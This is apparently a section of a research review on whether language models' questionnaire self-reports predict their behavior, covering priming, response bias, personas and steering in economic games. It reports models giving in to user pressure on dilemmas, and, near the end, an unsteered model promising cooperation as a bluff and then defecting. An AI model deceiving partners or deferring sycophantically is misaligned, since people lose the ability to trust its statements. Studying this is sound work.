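One could reasonably leave out the implicit bias task, because the theory concerns voluntary acts and the task is meant to measure automatic associations. Kocielnik and colleagues included it as a negative control, a test in which intention should not predict behavior in the usual way. One would expect such a control to show a correlation near zero, although in people, stated and implicit attitudes usually correlate positively, at about 0.15 to 0.25.

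Instead, they count a significant negative correlation as a success. They attribute it to compensatory effort, in which people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes express it more. A simpler explanation is that the models sort words by stereotype whichever strategy the questionnaire describes. Suppose a model rates unbiased sorting at 6.5 and intuitive sorting at 4, then produces the same heavily stereotyped list both times. Its alignment might be 0.1 with the unbiased strategy and 0.9 with the intuitive one. The correlation would be strongly negative even though the model's intentions had no effect on the sorting. An auditor should still care that a model endorses unbiased sorting and then sorts by stereotype, but in this case self-report fails to predict behavior.

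Eight of the 41 successes that Kocielnik and colleagues count among 77 planned correlations are negative correlations from the implicit bias task. The pooled correlation is 0.25 with this task and 0.40 without it. Reversing the task's sign, to match the way they count successes, would give about 0.43. Their averages for individual models keep the original sign, so a negative correlation on this task can count as a success and still lower a model's average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's −0.95 is one of the 41 successes, but it lowers the model's average from about −0.37 to −0.53.

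The choice among the four constructs that the items measure has a larger effect on single tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues named one primary construct for each task and also reported intention for every task.

| Task | Primary construct | Its correlation | Correlation for intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Conformity | Perceived norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Card task | Perceived control | 0.14 | 0.22 |

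The headline figures use the higher value in each row. Using only the primary constructs would give an average of about 0.37, and using only intention about 0.43, so the overall result holds under either rule. The conformity result is less secure, because perceived norm, the construct meant to capture social pressure, correlates at only 0.19. The assignment of constructs to tasks is also uncertain. One passage in the appendix links the card task to attitude and the quiz to perceived control, and attitude correlated with card play at only 0.02.

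Kocielnik and colleagues picked the best Theory of Planned Behavior construct and the best Big Five trait in the same way, so this selection doesn't explain the former's advantage. The comparison still favored the Theory of Planned Behavior, because its items come in two opposing versions, which can produce a large step in both ratings and behavior. The Big Five questionnaire has a single version and no such step. Kocielnik and colleagues accept this asymmetry because they wanted to test the value of asking about a specific act.

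Big Five scores also barely repeated. Across matched runs in the two kinds of conversation, a model's openness scores correlated at 0.01 and its neuroticism scores at 0.10, the highest of the five traits. With a repeatability of 0.10, a true correlation of 0.20 with behavior would appear as 0.20 × √0.10, or about 0.06, even if the behavior were measured perfectly. The null result is therefore good evidence that momentary changes in Big Five answers do not carry over into the next task. It is much weaker evidence on whether a lasting trait would predict behavior, because the settings produced almost no lasting differences.

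Comparing the models' averages gives different and less stable results. Models with higher average neuroticism turned fewer cards, as expected (standardized coefficient 0.63), but models with higher average openness showed more implicit bias, contrary to expectation (0.96). These are the only two significant results among eight such comparisons, and each is based on 11 models. They hardly justify Kocielnik and colleagues' suggestion that self-reports are useful for choosing among models.

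### When the task starts a new conversation

In the separate-conversation condition, the task ran with the same temperature, seed and system prompt as the questionnaire, but the model could not see the questionnaire or its own answers. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behavior in each condition. The last two columns show how well self-reports and behavior in one condition matched those in the other.

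| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Conformity (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card task (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

On conformity, the models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both conditions, but their behavior in one condition was unrelated to their behavior in the other. So the correlation collapsed because the behavior changed.

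| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Dilemmas on which the model gave in to the user | Cards turned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| About independent judgment, or a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| About deferring, or a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |

The models almost never gave in to social pressure after rating statements about independent judgment, but they gave in on more than half of the dilemmas when no questionnaire came first. An auditor who tested them only after the questionnaire would have concluded that they resist social pressure. Kocielnik and colleagues call the questionnaire's effect priming and recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict behavior in deployment. The group's later paper on models' internal activations, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik,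 Song and colleagues, 2026), uses separate sessions for the questionnaire and the behavioral test because a shared session "invites priming".

Adopting the named strategy cannot fully explain the models' behavior. Even after the questionnaire about deferring, the models deferred less than they did with no questionnaire. Its introduction warns that the user may suggest an answer, which might make a model warier of deferring, but the Big Five questionnaire has no such warning and reduced deference further. The Big Five questionnaire also raised the number of cards turned by almost half, though it doesn't mention cards or risk.

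The design doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's answers, because both remain in the conversation. Other research indicates that earlier answers alone can affect later ones. *AMEL* (2026) compares judgments of items presented alone with judgments of the same items after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the later ones by 0.12 to 0.25 standard deviations in code review, content moderation and judgments about meals, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models committed to a moral position far more often when the prompt described it as their own past judgment, although the effect was much weaker in newer models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates the effect further by placing a single "yes" or "no" in the model's previous turn and measuring the shift in its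 answer to a different question. How the earlier answer affects the later one depends on the model's size and training.

The shifts in *AMEL* are small compared with a fall in deference from 55% to 0%, so the wording of the questions probably contributes much of the priming. Researchers could test this by filling in the questionnaire with random ratings before the task. If a model still never deferred on the dilemmas after ratings that rejected independent judgment, the wording would be responsible.

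Some models had strongly negative consistency for conformity, including −0.96 for Qwen3-235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random variation between settings could hardly produce such values, but the scoring could. For example, a model might give in on 0% of dilemmas after the independence questionnaire and 43% after the deference questionnaire, which gives alignment scores of 1.00 and 0.43. If it gives in on 90% when no questionnaire comes first, its scores are 0.10 for independence and 0.90 for deference. The ranking of the two scores reverses, so the two sets correlate at close to −1.

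The same arithmetic changes what a correlation between separate conversations means. The task prompt no longer follows a questionnaire about either strategy, so the model's ordinary behavior is scored against both. The correlation mostly indicates whether that behavior fits the strategy the model prefers on the questionnaire. This is useful to know, but for each task it is close to a yes-or-no answer. A pooled correlation of −0.07 can combine strong matches in some models with strong mismatches in others.

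Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive correlation when pooled over all tasks. Haiku's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66, an increase that priming cannot explain. Qwen3-235B, the best-aligned model in Han and colleagues' study, went from 0.72 to −0.14. Negative correlations on the implicit bias task lower these averages, so they somewhat understate how many models remained predictable on the other tasks. On the quiz, however, the remaining correlation of 0.53 comes mainly from Haiku, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3, whose correlations were between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less.

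### Steadier self-reports under personas

Temperature and random seeds do not give a model a particular character that persists across conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 short personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who plays video games. They held the temperature at 0.2 and used the same persona for the questionnaire and the task.

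Self-reports became more repeatable, with consistency rising from 0.53 to 0.67 for stated intention and from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness. Their correlation with behavior in separate conversations did not recover. It went from −0.07 to 0.09 for conformity, stayed near 0.10 for the card task, and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for the quiz. No additional model showed a positive pooled correlation, and the two existing ones fell to 0.40 for Haiku and 0.50 for Llama.

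This rules out unstable self-reports as the only reason the link is missing. It is a weaker test of whether a persona can change behavior, because most of these descriptions give an occupation or a hobby and have no bearing on cards or moral disagreements. A discus thrower and a youth pastor may describe their openness differently without any reason to differ in how often they defer to a user.

Personas also produced one of the few promising results for the Big Five. Within one conversation, they raised the correlation between openness and the number of cards turned from 0.06 to 0.21, about the top of the human range. However, the rise was significant in only one of the two main analyses, and openness did not predict the quiz results in the expected direction, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

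### Risk personas in a foraging game

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote personas specifically about risk. Their main experiment pairs Llama 3.3 70B agents in a game where the two players must settle on a joint level of risk. To choose the personas, they first had agents play alone for 120 rounds. An agent picks one of nine locations and earns x² points at location x. Locations further out are closer to a predator, and an agent that is attacked loses 10 points. The agent must learn the chance of attack from experience.

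Okada and colleagues summarize each agent's play by a number θ, fitted so that its choices best match the value

V(x)·(x²)^θ − (1 − V(x))·10^θ,

where V(x) is the learned probability of being safe at location x. At θ = 1, the agent weighs points at face value. At lower values large rewards count for less, and at higher values they count for more. With θ at 0.33, the 81 points at the last location weigh about twice as much as the loss of 10. With θ at 1.40, they weigh about 19 times as much.

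They compared three ways of writing a persona, each with five prompts ranging from cautious to bold and 10 agents per prompt. The rank correlation measures how reliably θ rose as the prompts became bolder.

| Persona style | Rank correlation with θ | Range of average θ |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention ("When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option") | 0.92 | 0.00 to 1.34 |
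| Direct label ("You are a moderately risk-tolerant person") | 0.93 | 0.00 to 1.35 |
| Big Five description | 0.88 | 0.07 to 0.92 |

Personas about risk changed the agents' risk-taking more than Big Five personas did. But a plain risk label worked as well as statements built on the Theory of Planned Behavior, so the advantage seems to come from mentioning risk, not from the theory's distinction between attitudes and intentions. Okada and colleagues say the Big Five personas also disturbed the agents' learning. However, the fitted learning rate varied at least as much under the other two persona styles, so their figures don't show that this effect is specific to the Big Five.

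Part of the wider range also comes from agents that effectively stopped playing. In a larger test of the intention-style prompts, with 50 agents per prompt, every agent under the two most cautious prompts stayed at location 1 in every round. Their θ of 0.00 reflects a refusal to take any risk rather than a finely adjusted level of caution.

This comparison is not independent support for Kocielnik and colleagues. Both papers come largely from Caltech and share an author, Dean Mobbs, and Okada and colleagues cite Kocielnik and colleagues as a reason for using the Theory of Planned Behavior. Okada and colleagues also tested only one model and gave it no questionnaire, so their results are about how a prompt affects behavior, not whether self-reports predict it.

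Even the personas that reliably ordered the agents by risk did not produce the level of risk their wording described. For their risk-averse persona, Okada and colleagues told the agent that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly. Taken literally, those instructions describe a θ of 1, but the agents averaged 0.33.

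## Response bias as a source of questionnaire correlations

Trait scores may predict models' behavior poorly because they barely measure traits. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 56 instruction-tuned models with 29 scales and tasks, each meant to measure one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item inventory, and the other 24 came from Frey and colleagues' battery of risk questionnaires and tasks. On the Big Five scales, the models differed mostly in response bias.

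### Splitting an answer into trait, bias and noise

On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, meaning that the scorer reverses its answers. An anxious respondent agrees only with the first, while one who habitually agrees will endorse both.

Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

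Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is noise. The sign k_j is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. Over many items the noise averages out, so the mean raw answers to forward items (F) and reversed items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b.

Suppose a respondent has a neuroticism level of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3, and a bias of +1 toward agreeing. The respondent averages 3 on the forward items and 5 on the reversed ones. Half the difference between these averages is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the trait level is one point below the midpoint, at 2. The bias is half their sum minus the midpoint, (3 + 5)/2 − 3 = +1.

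Differences in the trait push F and R in opposite directions, and differences in bias push them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, then

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

A negative correlation ρ between F and R therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and a positive one means the opposite. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance.

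| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Response bias accounts for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five small or mid-sized models gave the same number to all 300 items, but the correlations stay clearly positive without them. The estimates are not very precise. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.75, which corresponds to a bias share between 71% and 88%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats models from the same family as unrelated respondents.

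Misreading of negated items, such as "I am not easily bothered", probably doesn't explain the correlations. Many reversed items contain a negation, but when Meyer and colleagues removed those items, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

### Who is biased, and in which direction

Among the 46 open-source models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25). None of these correlations was significant, but a sample of 46 needs a correlation of about −0.29 to reach significance, so bias may still decline modestly as models get larger. The ten proprietary models, which include versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their median bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large as people's on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reversed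 answers still correlated positively.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already found that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. Their measure of this "agree bias", which equals 2b in the notation above, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It averaged close to zero in a sample of about a million people.

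In the larger panel, some models lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Training that makes models sycophantic would be expected to push them all toward agreement, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that it is the cause. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about mostly legal texts. In English, the models tended to answer "no", and four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. The pattern did not appear consistently in German or Polish. The result may not carry over to self-descriptions, since the questions were about documents, but it shows that a model can favor a word regardless of the position it expresses.

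Some of what the equation counts as bias may be a reasonable response to items that do not apply to a model. A model does not go to parties, so if it must choose a number, it might disagree with both "I like to go to parties" and the opposite statement. Meyer and colleagues required a valid answer to every item. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, let nine models answer "N/A" instead. After up to five attempts per item, 13% of all items had no valid answer. The rate was 25% for Big Five extraversion items and 27% for emotional stability items. These figures include N/A answers, refusals and formatting errors. If inapplicable items cause part of the bias, the model is not answering carelessly, but its extraversion score is no more meaningful than if it were.

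### Reliability and profiles that depend on the items

Researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, which is how strongly the answers to its items correlate after reverse-scoring. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, and values above about 0.8 usually count as good. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between a model panel's answers fell almost linearly as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. In people the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.41), and balanced scales remained consistent.

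The equation explains this pattern. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(θ) + Var(b), and two with opposite keying have a covariance of Var(θ) − Var(b). In a long balanced scale, the two kinds of pairs are about equally common, so the bias terms cancel and the average covariance is about Var(θ). If the trait variance is small, the scale's internal consistency is therefore low. A high alpha on a forward-keyed scale is poor evidence that a model has the trait, because the bias variance also raises alpha.

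The choice of items also changes the profile. Suppose a model sits at the midpoint of 3 on every trait and has a bias of +0.5 toward agreeing. It would score 3.5 on agreeableness if the questionnaire used only forward items for that trait, and 2.5 on neuroticism if it used only reversed items there. A developer who chose the items this way could present the model as warm and calm when the scores reflect only its tendency to agree.

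Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on the instruments that allowed it. Their index of average bias was 0.48 for open-source models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for people. The human figure understates the bias of individual people because it comes from a profile averaged over all respondents, in which biases in opposite directions cancel. This problem does not affect the comparison between open-source and proprietary models.

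### Derivation: unrelated traits that correlate at 0.85

The same equation implies that response bias can create correlations between traits. Take two scales with only forward-keyed items that measure unrelated traits θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose that each model has the same bias b on both. With enough items to average out the noise, and measuring from the midpoint, the scores are

S₁ = θ₁ + b

S₂ = θ₂ + b.

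If each trait has a variance of 0.15 and the bias has a variance of 0.85, which is close to the middle of the range for models, then both scores have a variance of 1. The scores share only the bias, so they correlate at 0.85.

If a proportion p of the items is reversed, recoding also reverses the bias on those items, and each score becomes θ + (1 − 2p)b. For two scales with the same p, the correlation is

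0.85(1 − 2p)² / [0.15 + 0.85(1 − 2p)²].

| Reversed items | Correlation with a bias share of 85% | Correlation with a bias share of 12%, as in people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A questionnaire with five forward-keyed scales would produce a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of scales. Factor analysis would yield a single factor on which each scale loads at √0.85, or about 0.92. An analyst might well call this factor a general factor of personality, even though the five traits are unrelated.

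The derivation assumes that a model's bias is the same on both scales. If the two biases correlate at only c, the correlation between forward-keyed scores falls to 0.85c. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within a single inventory. Researchers usually calculate trait correlations from a single inventory, so c is probably high for those correlations.

This correlation does not predict a correlation in behavior. Suppose θ₁ affects how much a model shares, θ₂ affects how many cards it turns over, and b affects neither. Sharing and card play are then unrelated, even though the questionnaire scores correlate at 0.85. Each score also predicts the corresponding behavior less well, because only 15% of its variance comes from the trait. If the trait correlated with the behavior at 0.20, the score would correlate with it at 0.20 × √0.15, or about 0.08.

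Response bias can also make an edit seem to spill over broadly into other traits. Fine-tuning that makes a model less inclined to agree would lower all five forward-keyed scores at once, even if the model's behavior had not changed.

A habit of agreeing, one form of response bias, probably doesn't explain every trait correlation in models. On mostly forward-keyed scales, this habit raises neuroticism along with the other traits, but in Han and colleagues' regression for tuned models, neuroticism had the opposite sign to the other four. A model that describes itself favorably would produce that pattern by claiming to be both diligent and calm. Balanced keying does not remove this tendency, because the model agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues' method counts this tendency as trait variance, so even the 10–19%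 of the variance that they attribute to traits may include differences in how favorably models describe themselves.

### Option labels in behavioral tasks

The same problem can arise in a behavioral task. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose the letter B will appear risk-seeking. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes this kind of tendency as specific to each model, so a fixed label shifts each model's score by its own constant amount. Repeating the task with the same labels does not remove this error.

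If a model's label preference in the task is unrelated to its questionnaire bias, it adds variation to the task score and weakens the correlation with the trait score. If the two are related, for example because the model generally leans toward the last option, the questionnaire could seem to predict behavior when it shares only a format with the task. Meyer and colleagues found that bias was less stable between questionnaires and tasks than within either, so label preference seems more likely to weaken the correlation.

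Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioral tasks offer "no refuge" from response bias, but the evidence for this is more limited than for questionnaires. Only three of the 29 instruments are tasks. In one of them, a set of choices between described gambles, the position of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains and takes it with losses, as people often do, would therefore keep choosing the same label and appear biased. The Columbia Card Task requires a history of earlier draws, so they ran it only in a separate condition that inserted the recorded choices of human players.

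Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated label preference from risk preference more directly. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios labeled A and B, each with a stated average return and standard deviation, then swapped the labels and asked again. If the log-odds of choosing A over B are 1.5 with the original labels and −0.5 after the swap, half the difference, (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, is the preference for the portfolio first labeled A, and half the sum, 0.5, is the preference for the label A.

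The label preference was strong when nothing else distinguished the options. Buchanan and Foster offered pairs of identical portfolios and scored each model from 0 (always chose the same label) to 1 (treated the labels equally). Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. But when one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, the models chose it regardless of its label. After the correction, all 12 models were risk-averse, and the strength of their aversion varied by a factor of nearly four.

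These results are compatible with the high bias shares on questionnaires, because those shares concern only differences between models. Even a real aversion to risk affects only the average, not the variance, if every model has it to the same degree. The measured differences in risk aversion also suggest that a corrected task can distinguish models by more than their bias toward certain answer letters. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether any questionnaire predicts those differences, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

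### Repeatable profiles in nine models

Shao and colleagues report results more favorable to questionnaires. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with 157 items on personality, moral views and social attitudes. Each model completed them five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a new conversation.

The models answered consistently across repetitions. Shao and colleagues trained standard classifiers on four of the five repetitions and had them identify the models in the fifth. The classifiers were right 81–83% of the time using the answers alone, compared with 11% by chance. They were right 67–78% of the time using only which items a model left unanswered, and about 84% using both. The best classifiers were still right 73–78% of the time when trained on one language and tested on the other.

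A questionnaire can give similar scores each time (repeatability) without measuring the intended trait (validity). For example, a model that always leans toward agreement gets repeatable scores, and a classifier can use that lean to recognize the model as easily as it could use a real trait. Shao and colleagues accept this distinction and call for tests against behavior outside questionnaires. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality had only weak positive, or even negative, correlations with their behavior.

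The classifiers may have picked up more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million word ratings from ten open-weight models on qualities such as morality, excitement and concreteness. They divided the variance into four parts: what the models have in common, each model's general bias, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. The particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. Models therefore differ in stable ways that depend on content, but Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether those differences predict behavior.

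Shao and colleagues also report a network of correlations between traits, in which helpful and stable traits contrast with dominance and harmful intent. They calculate it from 90 completed questionnaires, ten from each of nine models. With 90 independent respondents, a correlation of 0.21 is significant at the 5% level, but with nine it would have to reach 0.67. Repeating the questionnaire makes each model's profile more precise but doesn't add models, so the network is much less certain than it would be with 90 independent respondents.

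The high repeatability is compatible with the finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that models' Big Five scores correlated at no more than 0.10 between matched runs, because repeatability across models differs from repeatability within one model. Suppose that models' average agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and that each model's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Across models, first and second runs would correlate at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.0025), or about 0.98. Within any one model, the correlation would be zero because only the random variation is left. A questionnaire can therefore distinguish models almost perfectly and still give no information about when a particular model will act more agreeably than usual.

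Meyer and colleagues' 81–90% figure describes variation between models, each run at temperature zero in its default state. Response bias can create a correlation across runs of a single model only if the bias changes from run to run, for instance when a persona makes the model more inclined to agree. A constant bias shifts all the runs equally. Researchers who use personas or other edits can check for this change by reporting average answers to forward and reversed items separately, before and after the edit. If both averages rise, the bias has changed, and if they move apart, the model has changed its description of the trait.

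## Trait instructions and sharing in economic games

The link between personality and behavior looks much stronger when researchers assign a model a personality than when they ask it to describe its own. Yeh and colleagues varied the strength of an honesty-humility instruction and found that this strength correlated at 0.74 with how much money a model gave away in the dictator game. In people, questionnaire scores for honesty-humility correlate with giving at 0.26. The two figures measure different things, because the 0.74 is based on the strength of the instruction instead of a questionnaire score.

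### Blending two prompts

Yeh and colleagues wrote a prompt for each extreme of a trait. The one for high honesty-humility includes "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain" and a statement that the model has no interest in a lavish lifestyle. Both prompts end with an instruction to divide $100 of rewards with a coworker, keep whatever isn't given away, and explain the choice.

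For each next word t, the model computes one probability with the high-trait prompt, P_A(t), and another with the low-trait prompt, P_B(t). Yeh and colleagues combine them as

P′(t) = softmax(P_A(t) + λ(P_A(t) − P_B(t))).

Softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities, with larger numbers getting higher probabilities. λ sets the strength of the trait. Suppose the next word must be 50 or 10, and 50 has a probability of 0.8 with the high-trait prompt and 0.3 with the low-trait prompt. At λ = 10, the softmax inputs are 0.8 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.8 for 50 and 0.2 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.8 for 10, so the model almost always gives $50. At λ = −10, the inputs are −4.2 and 5.2, so the model almost always gives $10.

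The formula uses only the high-trait prompt at λ = 0 and only the low-trait prompt at λ = −1, so values between −1 and 0 produce characters between the two descriptions. In the dictator game, Yeh and colleagues used seven settings, from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. The setting of 0 is the high-trait prompt alone, and the other six exaggerate the difference between the prompts. Yeh and colleagues therefore didn't test any intermediate characters in this game, although the method is called interpolative decoding.

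| Trait in the prompts | Correlation of λ with the amount given | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Emotionality | −0.03 | −0.08 |

Yeh and colleagues point out that the traits come in the same order as in human studies. This is weak evidence on its own, since three traits have only six possible orders and a random order would match one time in six.

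The size of the correlations depends heavily on the design. A correlation rises when the predictor varies more, and here the researchers chose how much the trait varied. Almost nothing else varied except the order of the sentences in the prompt. If honesty-humility varied four times as much in a human sample, with the same effect per point and everything else unchanged, the human correlation would rise from 0.26 to about 0.73.

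The emotionality instruction had no effect on giving, but it clearly changed what the model wrote. Yeh and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate λ from the model's responses in three games: the dictator game, a version in which the player steals from the other person, and chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and can swerve. Always guessing the middle of the range would give an average squared error of about 13. The network's error was 2.96 for honesty-humility, 2.19 for agreeableness and 1.28 for emotionality. Some of the accuracy for emotionality may come from chicken, where a fearful character has a reason to swerve.

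The model that played the dictator game did not fill in a questionnaire. Yeh and colleagues gave questionnaires only in a separate experiment with Big Five prompts, where the answers correlated at 0.69 to 0.83 with the trait levels the prompts targeted. If the agreeableness instruction in the game had also moved questionnaire scores, with a correlation of 0.70, scores and giving would correlate at about 0.34 (0.70 × 0.49) across the settings, only because λ changed both. That correlation would not let an auditor use an unprompted model's agreeableness score to predict how much it will share.

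### Why sharing changes when conformity doesn't

Han and colleagues' agreeable persona changed self-reports far more than conformity, which is compatible with the dictator game results. Let s be the strength of an instruction, T the questionnaire score and B the behavior:

T = αs + noise

B = βs + noise.

The agreeable persona had a large α but a β near zero for conformity. The honesty-humility instruction had a large β for sharing, but nobody measured its α. α and β can differ because α depends on how closely the instruction resembles the questionnaire items, while β depends on whether the instruction gives the model a reason to prefer one of the options in the task.

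In the dictator game, a character who never takes advantage of others has an obvious reason not to keep $90 out of $100, and the prompt includes no competing goal, such as maximizing points. An agreeable character has no comparable reason to give in on the conformity test.

The honesty-humility result is less informative because the prompt comes so close to describing the generous choice that the model can make it just by following instructions. Yeh and colleagues' description also includes a sentence about not expecting social status. If the model still gave away more money when prompted with only that sentence, this would show a link between modesty and generosity that the prompt didn't supply, like the link in the human trait.

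### Repeated games

The same problem is easier to see in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played 10 rounds against each of five programmed opponents, with 100 repetitions.

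The models first completed a Big Five questionnaire. Their average agreeableness was almost identical, at 4.24 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. But GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated more than GPT-4o with an opponent that moved at random, and GPT-5 cooperated much less. GPT-5 also often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these three clearly differed in how much they cooperated despite their nearly equal scores.

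Sakai and colleagues then put each model's own scores into its prompt, with a verbal description of each trait and an instruction to consider them when making decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that exploited them and earned fewer points. GPT-5's cooperation rose to nearly 100% with the three cooperative or reciprocating opponents but hardly changed with an opponent that always defected. These changes suggest that the scores did not describe a disposition that already guided the models' play, because repeating such scores should have made little difference.

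The last experiment set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had the largest effect in all three models, and setting it to 1 reduced cooperation to 0% in GPT-4o and GPT-5. The other traits had little effect, apart from a small one for extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo. This is unsurprising given the wording of the trait descriptions. An agreeableness of 1 is described as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest", and a 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting", in a game where one of the two moves is called "Cooperate". The descriptions of the other four traits don't mention cooperation or self-interest.

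A model's default behavior has more influence when persona descriptions are less direct. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 personas with short life stories, such as a charming man who always thinks of profit. Each model played a similar game in Portuguese against GPT-4.1-mini, with one 15-round session per persona at each of two temperatures. Personas that Leon and colleagues classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. But both players split the money in about 74% of all rounds, even though nine of the 20 personas had a low agreeableness rating. Those nine must have reached a mutual split in at least 42% of their rounds, which would be their rate if the other 11 did so in every round. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3B, split in every round of most sessions.

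Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the Big Five ratings from the persona descriptions, so they are not self-reports either. The ratings also vary together across personas, so the differences in play cannot be attributed to a single trait.

### Changing activations instead of the prompt

If the words of an instruction nearly dictate the choice, researchers can remove them from the prompt and use activation steering instead, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. They found a direction for each Big Five trait by comparing the model's activations after prompts that described its personality as 100% or 0% that trait. They then added the direction while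 the model played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

| Median rate | Unsteered | Agreeableness raised |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with an opponent that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperating after a random opponent returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliating when a random opponent defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Announcing one move and playing the other | 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

The last row may reflect the rise in cooperation rather than a separate effect on honesty. In a sample response from Ong and colleagues, the unsteered model promises to cooperate as a bluff and then defects. A model that promises to cooperate and does so has a lying rate of zero, even if it would lie in other situations. A better test would include rounds in which an agent has decided to defect and must choose whether to admit it.

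Raising conscientiousness also reduced lying, to between 0.10 and 0.20. This differs from Sakai and colleagues' results with prompts and from the human pattern, in which conscientiousness has almost no correlation with behavior in economic games. One possible reason is that a prompt about being 100% conscientious is also more complimentary in general than one about being 0% conscientious, so the direction derived from the two prompts could make the model better behaved overall. Ong and colleagues did not test for this.

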